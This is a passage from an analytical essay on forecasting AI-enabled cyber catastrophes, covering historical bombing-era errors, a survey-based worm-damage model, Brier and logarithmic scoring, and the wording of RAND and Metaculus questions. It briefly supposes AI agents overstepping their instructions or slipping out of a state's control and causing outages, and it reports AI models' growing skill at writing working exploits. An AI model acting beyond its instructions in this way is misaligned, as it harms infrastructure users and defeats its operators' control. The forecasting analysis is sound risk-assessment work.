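The British planners who overestimated deaths also underestimated homelessness. According to *Arithmetic of Stress*, each ton of high explosive that fell on a large city destroyed about ten houses beyond repair and made another 25 temporarily uninhabitable. For every civilian killed, about 35 people had to leave their homes. By June 1941, about 2.25 million people had been homeless at some point. The scale of the problem surprised the authorities, who had prepared millions of burial forms but had given much less thought to housing survivors.

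Allied planners made a similar mistake when they overestimated how well Germany's electricity grid could adapt to attack. They decided not to bomb the power stations, partly because they believed that Germany could replace any lost power with supplies from other regions. German records later showed that the system had been short of capacity throughout the war and that officials feared the Allies would find out. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey calculated that destroying 45 large stations would have removed almost 40 per cent of generating capacity. Nobody knows how well Germany would have coped with that loss.

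A long quiet period can also be misleading. Lewis argues that after 25 years without a catastrophic cyberattack, people should invoke the idea of one cautiously, if at all, though he acknowledges that the past may not predict the future. If the chance of such an attack were 11 per cent a year, 25 quiet years would occur only about 5 per cent of the time, so the record is good evidence against a risk that high. But if the chance were 3 per cent a year, they would occur 47 per cent of the time, and there would still be a 53 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 25 years.

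Poor counting may also explain some of the apparent lack of harm from past disruptions. Lewis used the 2003 blackout as the model for an attack on the American grid and wrote that no one died in it. Eight years before he wrote this, Anderson and Bell had estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone.

Forecasters can easily leave out rare, very large events because recent records may contain none. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan was prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 its owner, Tokyo Electric Power, calculated that waves could reach more than 15 metres, but it had not built stronger defences by March 2011. That month a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. A forecast based on the plant's first 40 years would have put the risk close to zero, although geologists had found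 traces of a huge tsunami that struck further up the same coast in 869.

Forecasters have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt checked predictions he had commissioned in 2021. The forecasters had expected the best AI system to solve about 13 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022 and about 50 per cent by 2025, but it solved 50 per cent by June 2022. Progress was slower than they predicted on a test of recognising images altered to mislead the system.

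Abilities that matter in cyberattacks can improve just as quickly. Bahrami and colleagues report that in a US government contest, automated systems found 37 per cent of the flaws planted in software in 2024 and 86 per cent in 2025. A forecaster who relied on the 2024 result would have greatly underestimated what attackers could do a year later. But the systems also repaired 68 per cent of the planted flaws in 2025, so the same progress could help defenders.

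### How far AI weakens Lewis's case

Lewis gives three main reasons why a cyber catastrophe is implausible. Causing one takes skills and organisation that few attackers have, the states that do have them fear retaliation, and modern economies are harder to damage than they look. He also notes that every year for more than a decade, people predicted that non-state groups would acquire advanced capabilities within two or three years.

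AI mainly affects the first reason. Bahrami and colleagues argue that cyberattacks have stayed limited because human teams can prepare only so many targets and run only so many operations at once. An AI system could watch many targets continuously and look for a new way in whenever a repair closed the old one. That might also ease Maschmeyer's trilemma, because attackers could work faster without making as many mistakes. Bahrami and colleagues leave open whether AI removes the trilemma or only eases it.

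They acknowledge that nobody has publicly documented a complete AI-enabled campaign of this kind. Their strongest examples are two attacks on Iran that they attribute to Israel. In October 2021 about 80 per cent of Iran's more than 4,300 filling stations stopped working, and in December 2023, after Iran had had two years to improve its defences, about 70 per cent did. The attackers kept considerable control over the effects, sparing some stations and warning the emergency services in 2021. But the first attack came before today's AI tools existed, and it worked by destroying payment systems. It shows what a skilled state can do to many similar targets but gives little evidence of what AI would add.

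AI might also weaken the second reason by increasing the number of attackers. If three states were capable of a very large attack and each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of attempting one in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt would be 0.3 per cent. With 300 capable groups it would be 26 per cent, even if each group were as restrained as the states. The 26 per cent figure depends on the assumption that AI could give hundreds of groups a capability that few states have now, which would be a very large change.

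Fear of retaliation, Lewis's second reason, would do less to prevent accidents because it works by influencing what governments choose to do. General Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command, told Axios that a state that had broken into food or water systems might lose control of an AI agent and unintentionally cause an outage.

His third reason holds up better. AI doesn't make a factory less able to make up lost production or a town less able to truck in drinking water, though repeated attacks could still outpace recovery.

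### Bias, or only a memory for extreme forecasts?

A list of famous wrong predictions can make forecasters look biased even if they aren't. Suppose 100 people estimate the deaths from an attack. Half guess too high and half too low, and about two-thirds come within a factor of three of the truth. If their errors follow the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the highest estimate will typically be about 15 times too high. If newspapers print that estimate and historians later find it, the group will seem to have exaggerated wildly, although its median estimate was right.

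Axios asked seven former officials and security experts about a major AI-enabled attack. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said an attack on an unprecedented scale was "assured", perhaps in one year or in five. The others were less definite, but people are most likely to remember his answer if no such attack happens.

Memory can distort the record in the other direction too. Investigators found Tokyo Electric's low estimate because a disaster made people look for it. Companies and governments may hold many equally poor estimates that nobody will examine unless something goes wrong. Forecasters who correctly predict a surprise can also get too much credit. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found that economists who had been right about extreme outcomes tended to have worse records overall.

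The 1937 estimate of 600,000 deaths was the government's own planning assumption, so selective memory can't explain it. Other departments used the same casualty rate to calculate how many hospital beds and coffins they would need.

The 1940 paper by the Chiefs of Staff Committee is another useful test, because all its forecasts can be checked together. The Committee correctly predicted that Italy would enter the war, that the United States would support Britain and that Britain could survive air attack, but wrongly predicted that Spain and Portugal would fall under German control. It estimated that Germany had 5,500 front-line aircraft, about twice as many as Germany used in the Battle of Britain, and it greatly exaggerated the damage British bombing had already done to German oil and transport. Fear alone can't explain these errors, because the Committee overestimated Britain's success as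 well as Germany's strength.

Surveys are better evidence still, because they record ordinary answers as well as extreme ones. In 2004 the Pew Internet & American Life Project asked nearly 1,300 internet specialists and users whether a devastating attack would hit US networks or the power grid within ten years. Two-thirds said yes, but no such attack occurred. In 2014 the Pew Research Center asked a similar group whether a major cyberattack would cause widespread harm to a nation by 2025, with significant loss of life or losses of tens of billions of dollars, and 61 per cent said yes. NotPetya, the costliest attack with a careful estimate, caused losses of around $10 billion and so probably fell short, though someone who counted years of data theft as one attack might conclude that the forecast came true.

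The Pew respondents chose to take part, and people who worry about attacks may have been more likely to answer. But majorities that large, ten years apart, are evidence that many informed people expected too much destruction. The bias seems strongest in forecasts that a first blow will cause a sudden collapse. It is weaker or even reversed for slower and less dramatic harm, so forecasters can't correct it by reducing every estimate by the same proportion. Dividing the British estimates by ten would have given 60,000 deaths, almost exactly the wartime total. But it would also have cut the estimate of houses destroyed from 500,000 to 50,000, when the war destroyed 222,000.

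## Making and scoring probability forecasts

Forecasters often estimate each step separately because a single large estimate can hide several wrong assumptions, as the British casualty forecast of 1937 did. In GovAI's study of computer worms, Halstead and Righetti did this to estimate how much more damage data-destroying worms would do if AI gave many more people the skill to make them. They left out attacks that damage physical equipment, but a worm that wipes office computers can still stop work at a port or a hospital.

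### Willingness, ability and damage

Halstead and Righetti sorted attackers into five groups, from about a million hobbyists to roughly five states with the strongest hacking forces. They treated the expected yearly damage from each group as a product:

expected damage = P(willing) × P(able) × damage

To build the worm, an attacker needs an "elite exploit", the study's term for code that takes control of a computer remotely, without its user doing anything, and works on more than 10 million machines. The attacker must also build the rest of the worm around this exploit.

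The estimates came from Halstead and Righetti and from a small survey in two waves. In the summer of 2025, 8 cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters (people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments) took part. In the following December and January, 13 superforecasters answered again but only 4 experts did. The table shows those 4 experts' median answers for one year, assuming that AI improved no further. The last column is the product of the other three.

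| Attacker | At least one is willing | Can write an elite exploit | Can do the rest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Professional hacker | 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Team of 10 | 60% | 1% | 5% | 0.03% |
| State team of 100 | 57% | 27% | 55% | 8.5% |
| State team of 1,000 | 35% | 94% | 98% | 32% |

For a state team of 100, such as North Korea's or Iran's, the calculation is 0.57 × 0.27 × 0.55 = 0.085. To find the chance that at least one group attacks, a forecaster multiplies the chances that each group doesn't and subtracts the result from 1:

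1 − (0.9997 × 0.915 × 0.68) = 0.38

Adding up the last column would give 41 per cent, because it would count years with two attacks twice.

Even 38 per cent a year looks high, because only two data-destroying worms since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, have cost $1 billion or more, a rate of about 13 per cent a year. Multiplying the superforecasters' median answers gives 26 per cent, and multiplying Halstead and Righetti's own answers gives 4 per cent. The study simulated the spread of answers instead, so its results differ somewhat from these.

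Breaking the forecast down shows where people disagree. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that at least one ten-person team would be willing to release a worm meant to cause mass destruction at 4 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 90 per cent. The low figure is defensible because no criminal gang is known to have released such a worm, and the police would pursue one that did. The high figure is defensible too, because there are hundreds of such teams and only one would need to be willing. Better evidence on criminals' motives would therefore improve the forecast more than another test of an AI model's skill.

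### When the factors are linked

Multiplying the probabilities is right only if each one assumes that the earlier events have happened. The survey's 55 per cent was the chance that a state team could build the rest of the worm if given an elite exploit. A team skilled enough to write its own exploit would probably find the rest easy. If such a team were certain to succeed, the product would be 0.57 × 0.27 × 1, or 15 per cent instead of 8.5.

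Skilled teams may instead be less willing to release a worm. Halstead and Righetti note that elite exploits are valuable for spying, and that North Korea has made far more money from targeted thefts than from WannaCry. If only 20 per cent of teams with the necessary skill were willing to use it on a worm, the product would fall to about 5 per cent. Forecasters who accept every number in the table could therefore arrive at 5, 8.5 or 15 per cent, depending on how they think skill and willingness are linked.

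Errors in the factors can also be linked, because someone who overrates hackers in general will probably set all three too high. If each is 30 per cent too high, the product is about 2.2 times what it should be. This is one reason Halstead and Righetti kept their model simple. They also asked respondents directly for the chance of a very costly worm, as a check on the calculation.

### What the survey expected from better AI

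In the first wave, respondents gave two estimates of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026. For one, they assumed that AI stopped improving. For the other, they assumed that anyone could download the best AI models, without safeguards, and that a study at the end of 2025 had found that these models let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits within three months.

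Assuming the better AI, the median expert's estimate was 41 per cent, 3.5 times the figure without it, which was therefore about 12 per cent. The median superforecaster's estimate rose from about 5 to 15 per cent. Neither pair of numbers can be scored as a prediction about 2026, because AI kept improving but nobody published such a study, so neither assumption came true. The respondents also knew that they would never be scored, so they had less reason to be careful.

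To turn the answers into an ordinary forecast, one needs the probability that AI reaches the assumed level, here called u:

P(attack) = 0.41u + 0.12(1 − u)

With the experts' figures, this is 15 per cent if u is 10 per cent and 27 per cent if u is 50 per cent. A forecaster therefore has to estimate when AI will reach that level. The study's summary gives median dates of 2031 for the experts and 2029 for the superforecasters, but a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030.

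Halstead and Righetti now call these dates conservative. In Anthropic's own reported results, its model Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while the more capable Claude Mythos did so 181 times. Halstead and Righetti don't think AI has reached the assumed level, partly because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public. But they find it hard to rule out that a version without those safeguards would reach that level.

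The survey also shows how much a tiny probability can add to an estimate of expected damage. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1 per cent chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026, even if AI did not improve. If that damage were $5 trillion, this chance would add $5 billion to the expected total, half of the median superforecaster's $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the $10 billion total implausible, because damage from past worms averaged about $1 billion a year. Nobody could realistically observe enough years to tell whether the right probability was 0.1 or 0.01 per cent.

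### Scoring one forecast about infrastructure

To be scored, a forecast needs a question with a deadline. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked whether this would happen to critical national infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. The question opened on 19 December 2025, and 67 people made 327 forecasts. Their final combined probability was 4 per cent, and the question resolved No on the day of the deadline.

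The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

(0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Forecasters who gave a 4 per cent chance to an attack that didn't happen would score 0.0016. If the attack had happened, they would have scored 0.92. The score of 0.0016 is weak evidence of skill, because anyone who always answers "0 per cent" would have scored better.

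The No is also weak evidence about whether 4 per cent was the right number. The probability of a No was 0.96 if the true chance of a Yes was 4 per cent, and 0.90 if it was 10 per cent, so the result favours 4 over 10 per cent by only 1.07 to 1 (0.96/0.90). It would take 47 independent questions like this, all resolving No, to favour 4 per cent by 20 to 1. A single Yes would favour 10 per cent by 2.5 to 1, enough to cancel the evidence from about 14 Nos.

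Over many questions, the Brier score rewards honest estimates. If events of this kind happen 10 per cent of the time, a forecaster who says 10 per cent will average 0.0900 and one who says 4 per cent will average 0.0936. The gap is so small that it will take a long time to distinguish from luck.

For very rare disasters, the logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, separates forecasters better than the Brier score does. If a national blackout occurs, a forecaster who had said 1 per cent and one who had said 0.1 per cent get almost the same Brier score, 0.98 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who had said 0 per cent gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score.

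Another weakness of the 4 per cent as evidence of foresight is that it was the last figure before the question closed, when the forecasters had already seen six months of news. A utility planning its budget in December would have needed the forecast as it stood then. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, therefore also scores predictions at a fixed early time. For one of its infrastructure questions, that time was two days after the question opened.

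### What the RAND rules could miss or count

A Yes on the RAND question required substantial use of AI, attribution to a state or state-linked group, and a measurable disruption. The attribution rule would exclude attacks by criminals, however many people lost service, and break-ins by AI agents that nobody intended. The question also excluded disruptions that resulted solely from defensive measures. An attack like the one on Colonial Pipeline might therefore be excluded under both rules, because criminals carried it out and the company itself shut down the pipeline.

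Small events could count under the question's rules, which accepted AI-written phishing messages as substantial use of AI and listed government services as critical infrastructure. An outage of two hours or a loss of more than $1 million could be enough. If a state-linked group used a chatbot to write a phishing email and knocked a town council's payment page offline for an afternoon, the question could resolve Yes. A forecast of 4 per cent for that whole range of events doesn't show how likely a serious one is.

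Two incidents from July 2026, just after the deadline, show how hard the rules would have been to apply.

| Rule | Small British generator | Minnesota water systems |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial use of AI | None reported | Possible, but no agency has confirmed it |
| Attribution to a state | Newspapers blamed Iran-linked hackers | Suspected Iranian hackers; no formal federal finding |
| Disruption | Four days, unless the shutdown was a precaution | One treatment plant offline for nearly two hours |

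The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* notes that the British government had not formally attributed the attack on the generator, but a security firm's assessment could also have satisfied the rule. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents, but that assessment did not link them to a government.

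In Minnesota, a judge would have had to decide whether nearly two hours was long enough. That was just short of the rules' two-hour example, but the rules also accepted unauthorised access to industrial controls that disrupted operations for any length of time. They counted an attack as using AI if credible reports called it "AI-enabled" or something similar, so a journalist's wording could have settled that point before investigators examined the computers.

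Another problem is that a question can resolve before the public learns of an attack. SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026) reports that the story came out on 22 August, three to seven weeks after the attack. Had the attack happened in mid-June and been disclosed after the same delay, the RAND question would have resolved No before the story came out. Attribution can take even longer. According to Newsday, Danish authorities spoke in December 2025 about a 2024 attack on a water company that left some homes without water, one of several attacks that officials link to Russia. Sweden did not name a pro-Russian group for an attack on a heating plant until the following year.

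Suppose the true chance of a qualifying attack is 10 per cent, and 60 per cent of such attacks are made public and attributed to a state before the question resolves. The question would resolve Yes only 6 per cent of the time, and after a No there would still be about a 4 per cent chance that an attack had occurred. A forecaster who wants a good score should predict how the question will resolve, but an emergency planner needs the chance of an attack. A later resolution date would narrow the gap between the two probabilities by allowing more time for attacks to be disclosed and attributed.

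### Why other forecasts seem to disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Metaculus has several related questions. One of them, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), drew 84 forecasters. The other Metaculus figures in the table date from late 2025.

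| Forecasters | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | End of 2050 | 62% |
| Same survey, superforecasters | Same event | End of 2050 | 70% |
| Same survey, public | Same event | End of 2050 | 35% |
| Metaculus | G20 infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion, widely attributed to an AI cyberattack | Before 2025 | 1%; resolved No |
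| Metaculus | Significant US blackout from a cyberattack targeting AI systems | Before 2028 | 11% |
| Metaculus | AI malfunction with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage | Before 2032 | 80% |
| Metaculus | AI malfunction with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage | Before 2032 | 40% |

The 62 per cent and the 1 per cent don't conflict, because they are answers to very different questions. The survey's deadline was about 24.5 years away, and the Metaculus question's was about 1.5 years away. The survey also covers any kind of AI-driven harm. Its respondents most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, but they also considered military systems and transport accidents.

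The survey's two thresholds are also far apart. US transport officials value a life at $13 million, so 50 deaths correspond to $650 million, less than a hundredth of $100 billion. Much of the 62 per cent may therefore come from accidents that kill a few dozen people, and it would be a serious mistake to quote it as the chance of a $100 billion disaster.

Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50 per cent chance that the event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035, and apparently a 25 per cent chance that it would happen by 2031. On that reading, the experts' overall chance of an event by 2031 is 0.62 × 0.25, or about 16 per cent, and the superforecasters' is about 18 per cent.

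Those figures conflict with the Metaculus forecast. An event with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage easily passes the survey's threshold, so it can't be more likely than an event that only has to meet that threshold over the same period. Yet the Metaculus forecasters gave it a 40 per cent chance of happening before 2032, and they were counting only malfunctions. Averaging the two groups' answers would hide this disagreement, which may arise because they understood "AI-driven" and "precipitated by AI malfunction" differently, or because one group may be far more worried.

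Experts in a survey described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* were more pessimistic still. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion of damage. If each of the 18 risks had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if the risks were independent and 10 per cent if they always occurred together. The definition of catastrophe also includes harms that are hard to measure, such as the collapse of democratic norms, which may partly explain why these estimates are higher than the other survey's.

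The 11 per cent probability of a US blackout is easy to misuse, because it concerns attacks *on* AI systems rather than attacks that use them. Narrow wording can also exclude an event that seems clearly to qualify. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

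When forecasts have distant deadlines, it takes a long time to learn which group to trust. Sentinel, a team of forecasters that publishes a weekly bulletin on global risks, often gives probabilities for events only weeks or months away. Forecasters can establish a track record much faster this way, although accuracy on near-term events may not carry over to a disaster that has never happened.

### Turning two warnings into forecasts

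On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the letter described a "limited window" for strengthening defences but contained no commitments, deadlines or specific investments. Rankiteo's *Siemens and OpenAI*, which relays a Fox News opinion article, quotes its prediction that such attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months.

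Andreas Stuhlmüller runs Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools. In October, after the attack on French supermarkets, he said it was plausible that within a year AI-powered attacks could target the power grid, financial systems, internet infrastructure or water supplies, according to Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water*.

Similar warnings had come before. Axios' *AI will supercharge cyber weapons within two years, experts warn* (2025) reports that the British security start-up Goldilock said the world had about two years to prepare for AI-powered cyber weapons that could evade existing defences. GMX's *Advanced AI 'months' away from causing catastrophic cyber attacks* (2026) describes a June statement by the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries.

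| Warning | When it falls due | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Goldilock, January 2025 | About January 2027 | How many attacks, and which defences they must evade |
| Five intelligence agencies, June 2026 | "Months" | What is catastrophic, and how likely it is |
| Open letter, August 2026 | "Coming months" | How to count attacks and judge sophistication |
| Stuhlmüller, October 2026 | October 2027 | Probability, size, and whether anyone must lose service |

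The open letter's prediction is about attacks, so it could come true without anyone losing power or water. Checking it would require a fixed period, such as the six months to the end of February 2027, and a starting level for comparison. Counting news reports would be a poor measure, because the letter itself encourages people to look for AI. It would be better to have the same few security firms report, for each period, the share of their break-in investigations in which they found that AI had done much of the technical work. The forecast could then be that this share will at least double from a year earlier. With only 40 investigations in each period, a rise from 3 such cases to 6 could easily be due to chance, so the firms would need to pool many more investigations.

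To measure sophistication, a judge could count how many of those attacks spread from an office network into operational technology. The signatories would also have to give a probability. Many of them sell AI or security products, which is a good reason for someone else to do the counting, though it doesn't prove the signatories wrong.

Stuhlmüller's warning needs a more specific verb than "target" to be scored as a forecast. Attackers already target power and water systems, and US agencies had warned two months earlier of AI-written scripts for industrial controllers, so part of his warning, read literally, had arguably come true before he gave it. If the warning is instead read as saying only that such an event is plausible, nothing could refute it, because a plausible event may not happen.

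A checkable version of the forecast would be that, by 31 October 2027, a cyberattack in which AI did much of the technical work will leave at least 100,000 people without electricity, mains water or card payments for 24 hours. If Stuhlmüller gave this a 30 per cent probability and it didn't happen, his Brier score would be 0.09, while a forecaster who gave it 5 per cent would score 0.0025. If it did happen, Stuhlmüller would score 0.49 and the other forecaster 0.90.

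His advice to prepare for two weeks of disruption could be sensible for some households even if the chance of an AI-enabled blackout were very small, so we can't infer the missing probability from it. He suggests a battery and solar panel costing about $1,250. A household that would pay $5,000 to get through one long power cut more comfortably should buy them if it expects at least a 25 per cent chance of needing them while they last. If they last ten years, that is under 3 per cent a year, including power cuts caused by storms.

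### A template for infrastructure forecasts

The example below uses invented probabilities.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Cause | A cyberattack on a US operator or one of its suppliers |
| Size | At least 100,000 people lose electricity, mains water or card payments |
| Duration | At least 24 hours without a break |
| Initial failure | Between 1 January and 31 December 2027 |
| Time to effect | Users lose service within 60 days of the initial failure, so by 29 February 2028 |
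| Precautionary shutdowns | Count, but the judges record them separately |
| AI's role | A published investigation identifies major technical steps that an AI system carried out |
| Judges | Three named people, none of whom made a forecast |
| Date of resolution | Provisional on 31 March 2028, final on 31 December 2028 |
| Probability | 4% for the outage; 25% for AI's role if there is one; 1% for both |

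The time window starts at the initial failure rather than the break-in, because intruders can wait for years before acting. To forecast the effects of an AI agent that oversteps its instructions, or of a faulty controller, the forecaster would change the cause and keep most of the other items.

Giving AI's role its own probability lets judges score the rest of the forecast when evidence about that role is missing. If 200,000 people lose water and no investigator ever publishes how the attackers worked, the judges can still score the 4 per cent. They would leave the 25 per cent for AI's role unscored, because missing evidence wouldn't show that the attackers worked without AI.

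Forecasters can learn faster by giving probabilities for several sizes of outage. For the same period, they might give 15 per cent for an outage affecting at least 10,000 people, 4 per cent for at least 100,000 and 0.5 per cent for at least a million. An outage that reaches a larger threshold also counts towards the smaller ones, so the probabilities must not rise as the thresholds do. Outages will reach the smallest threshold more often, and a few years of results would show whether the forecaster is badly wrong about ordinary outages. Those results would be weaker evidence about forecasts of the largest outages, because causing one may require coordination that small attacks don't.

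The gap between the two resolution dates allows for late disclosure. If the judges find no qualifying outage by March 2028, the 4 per cent forecast gets a provisional score of 0.0016. If an operator admits in September that an attack caused a long outage the previous year, the final score becomes 0.92.
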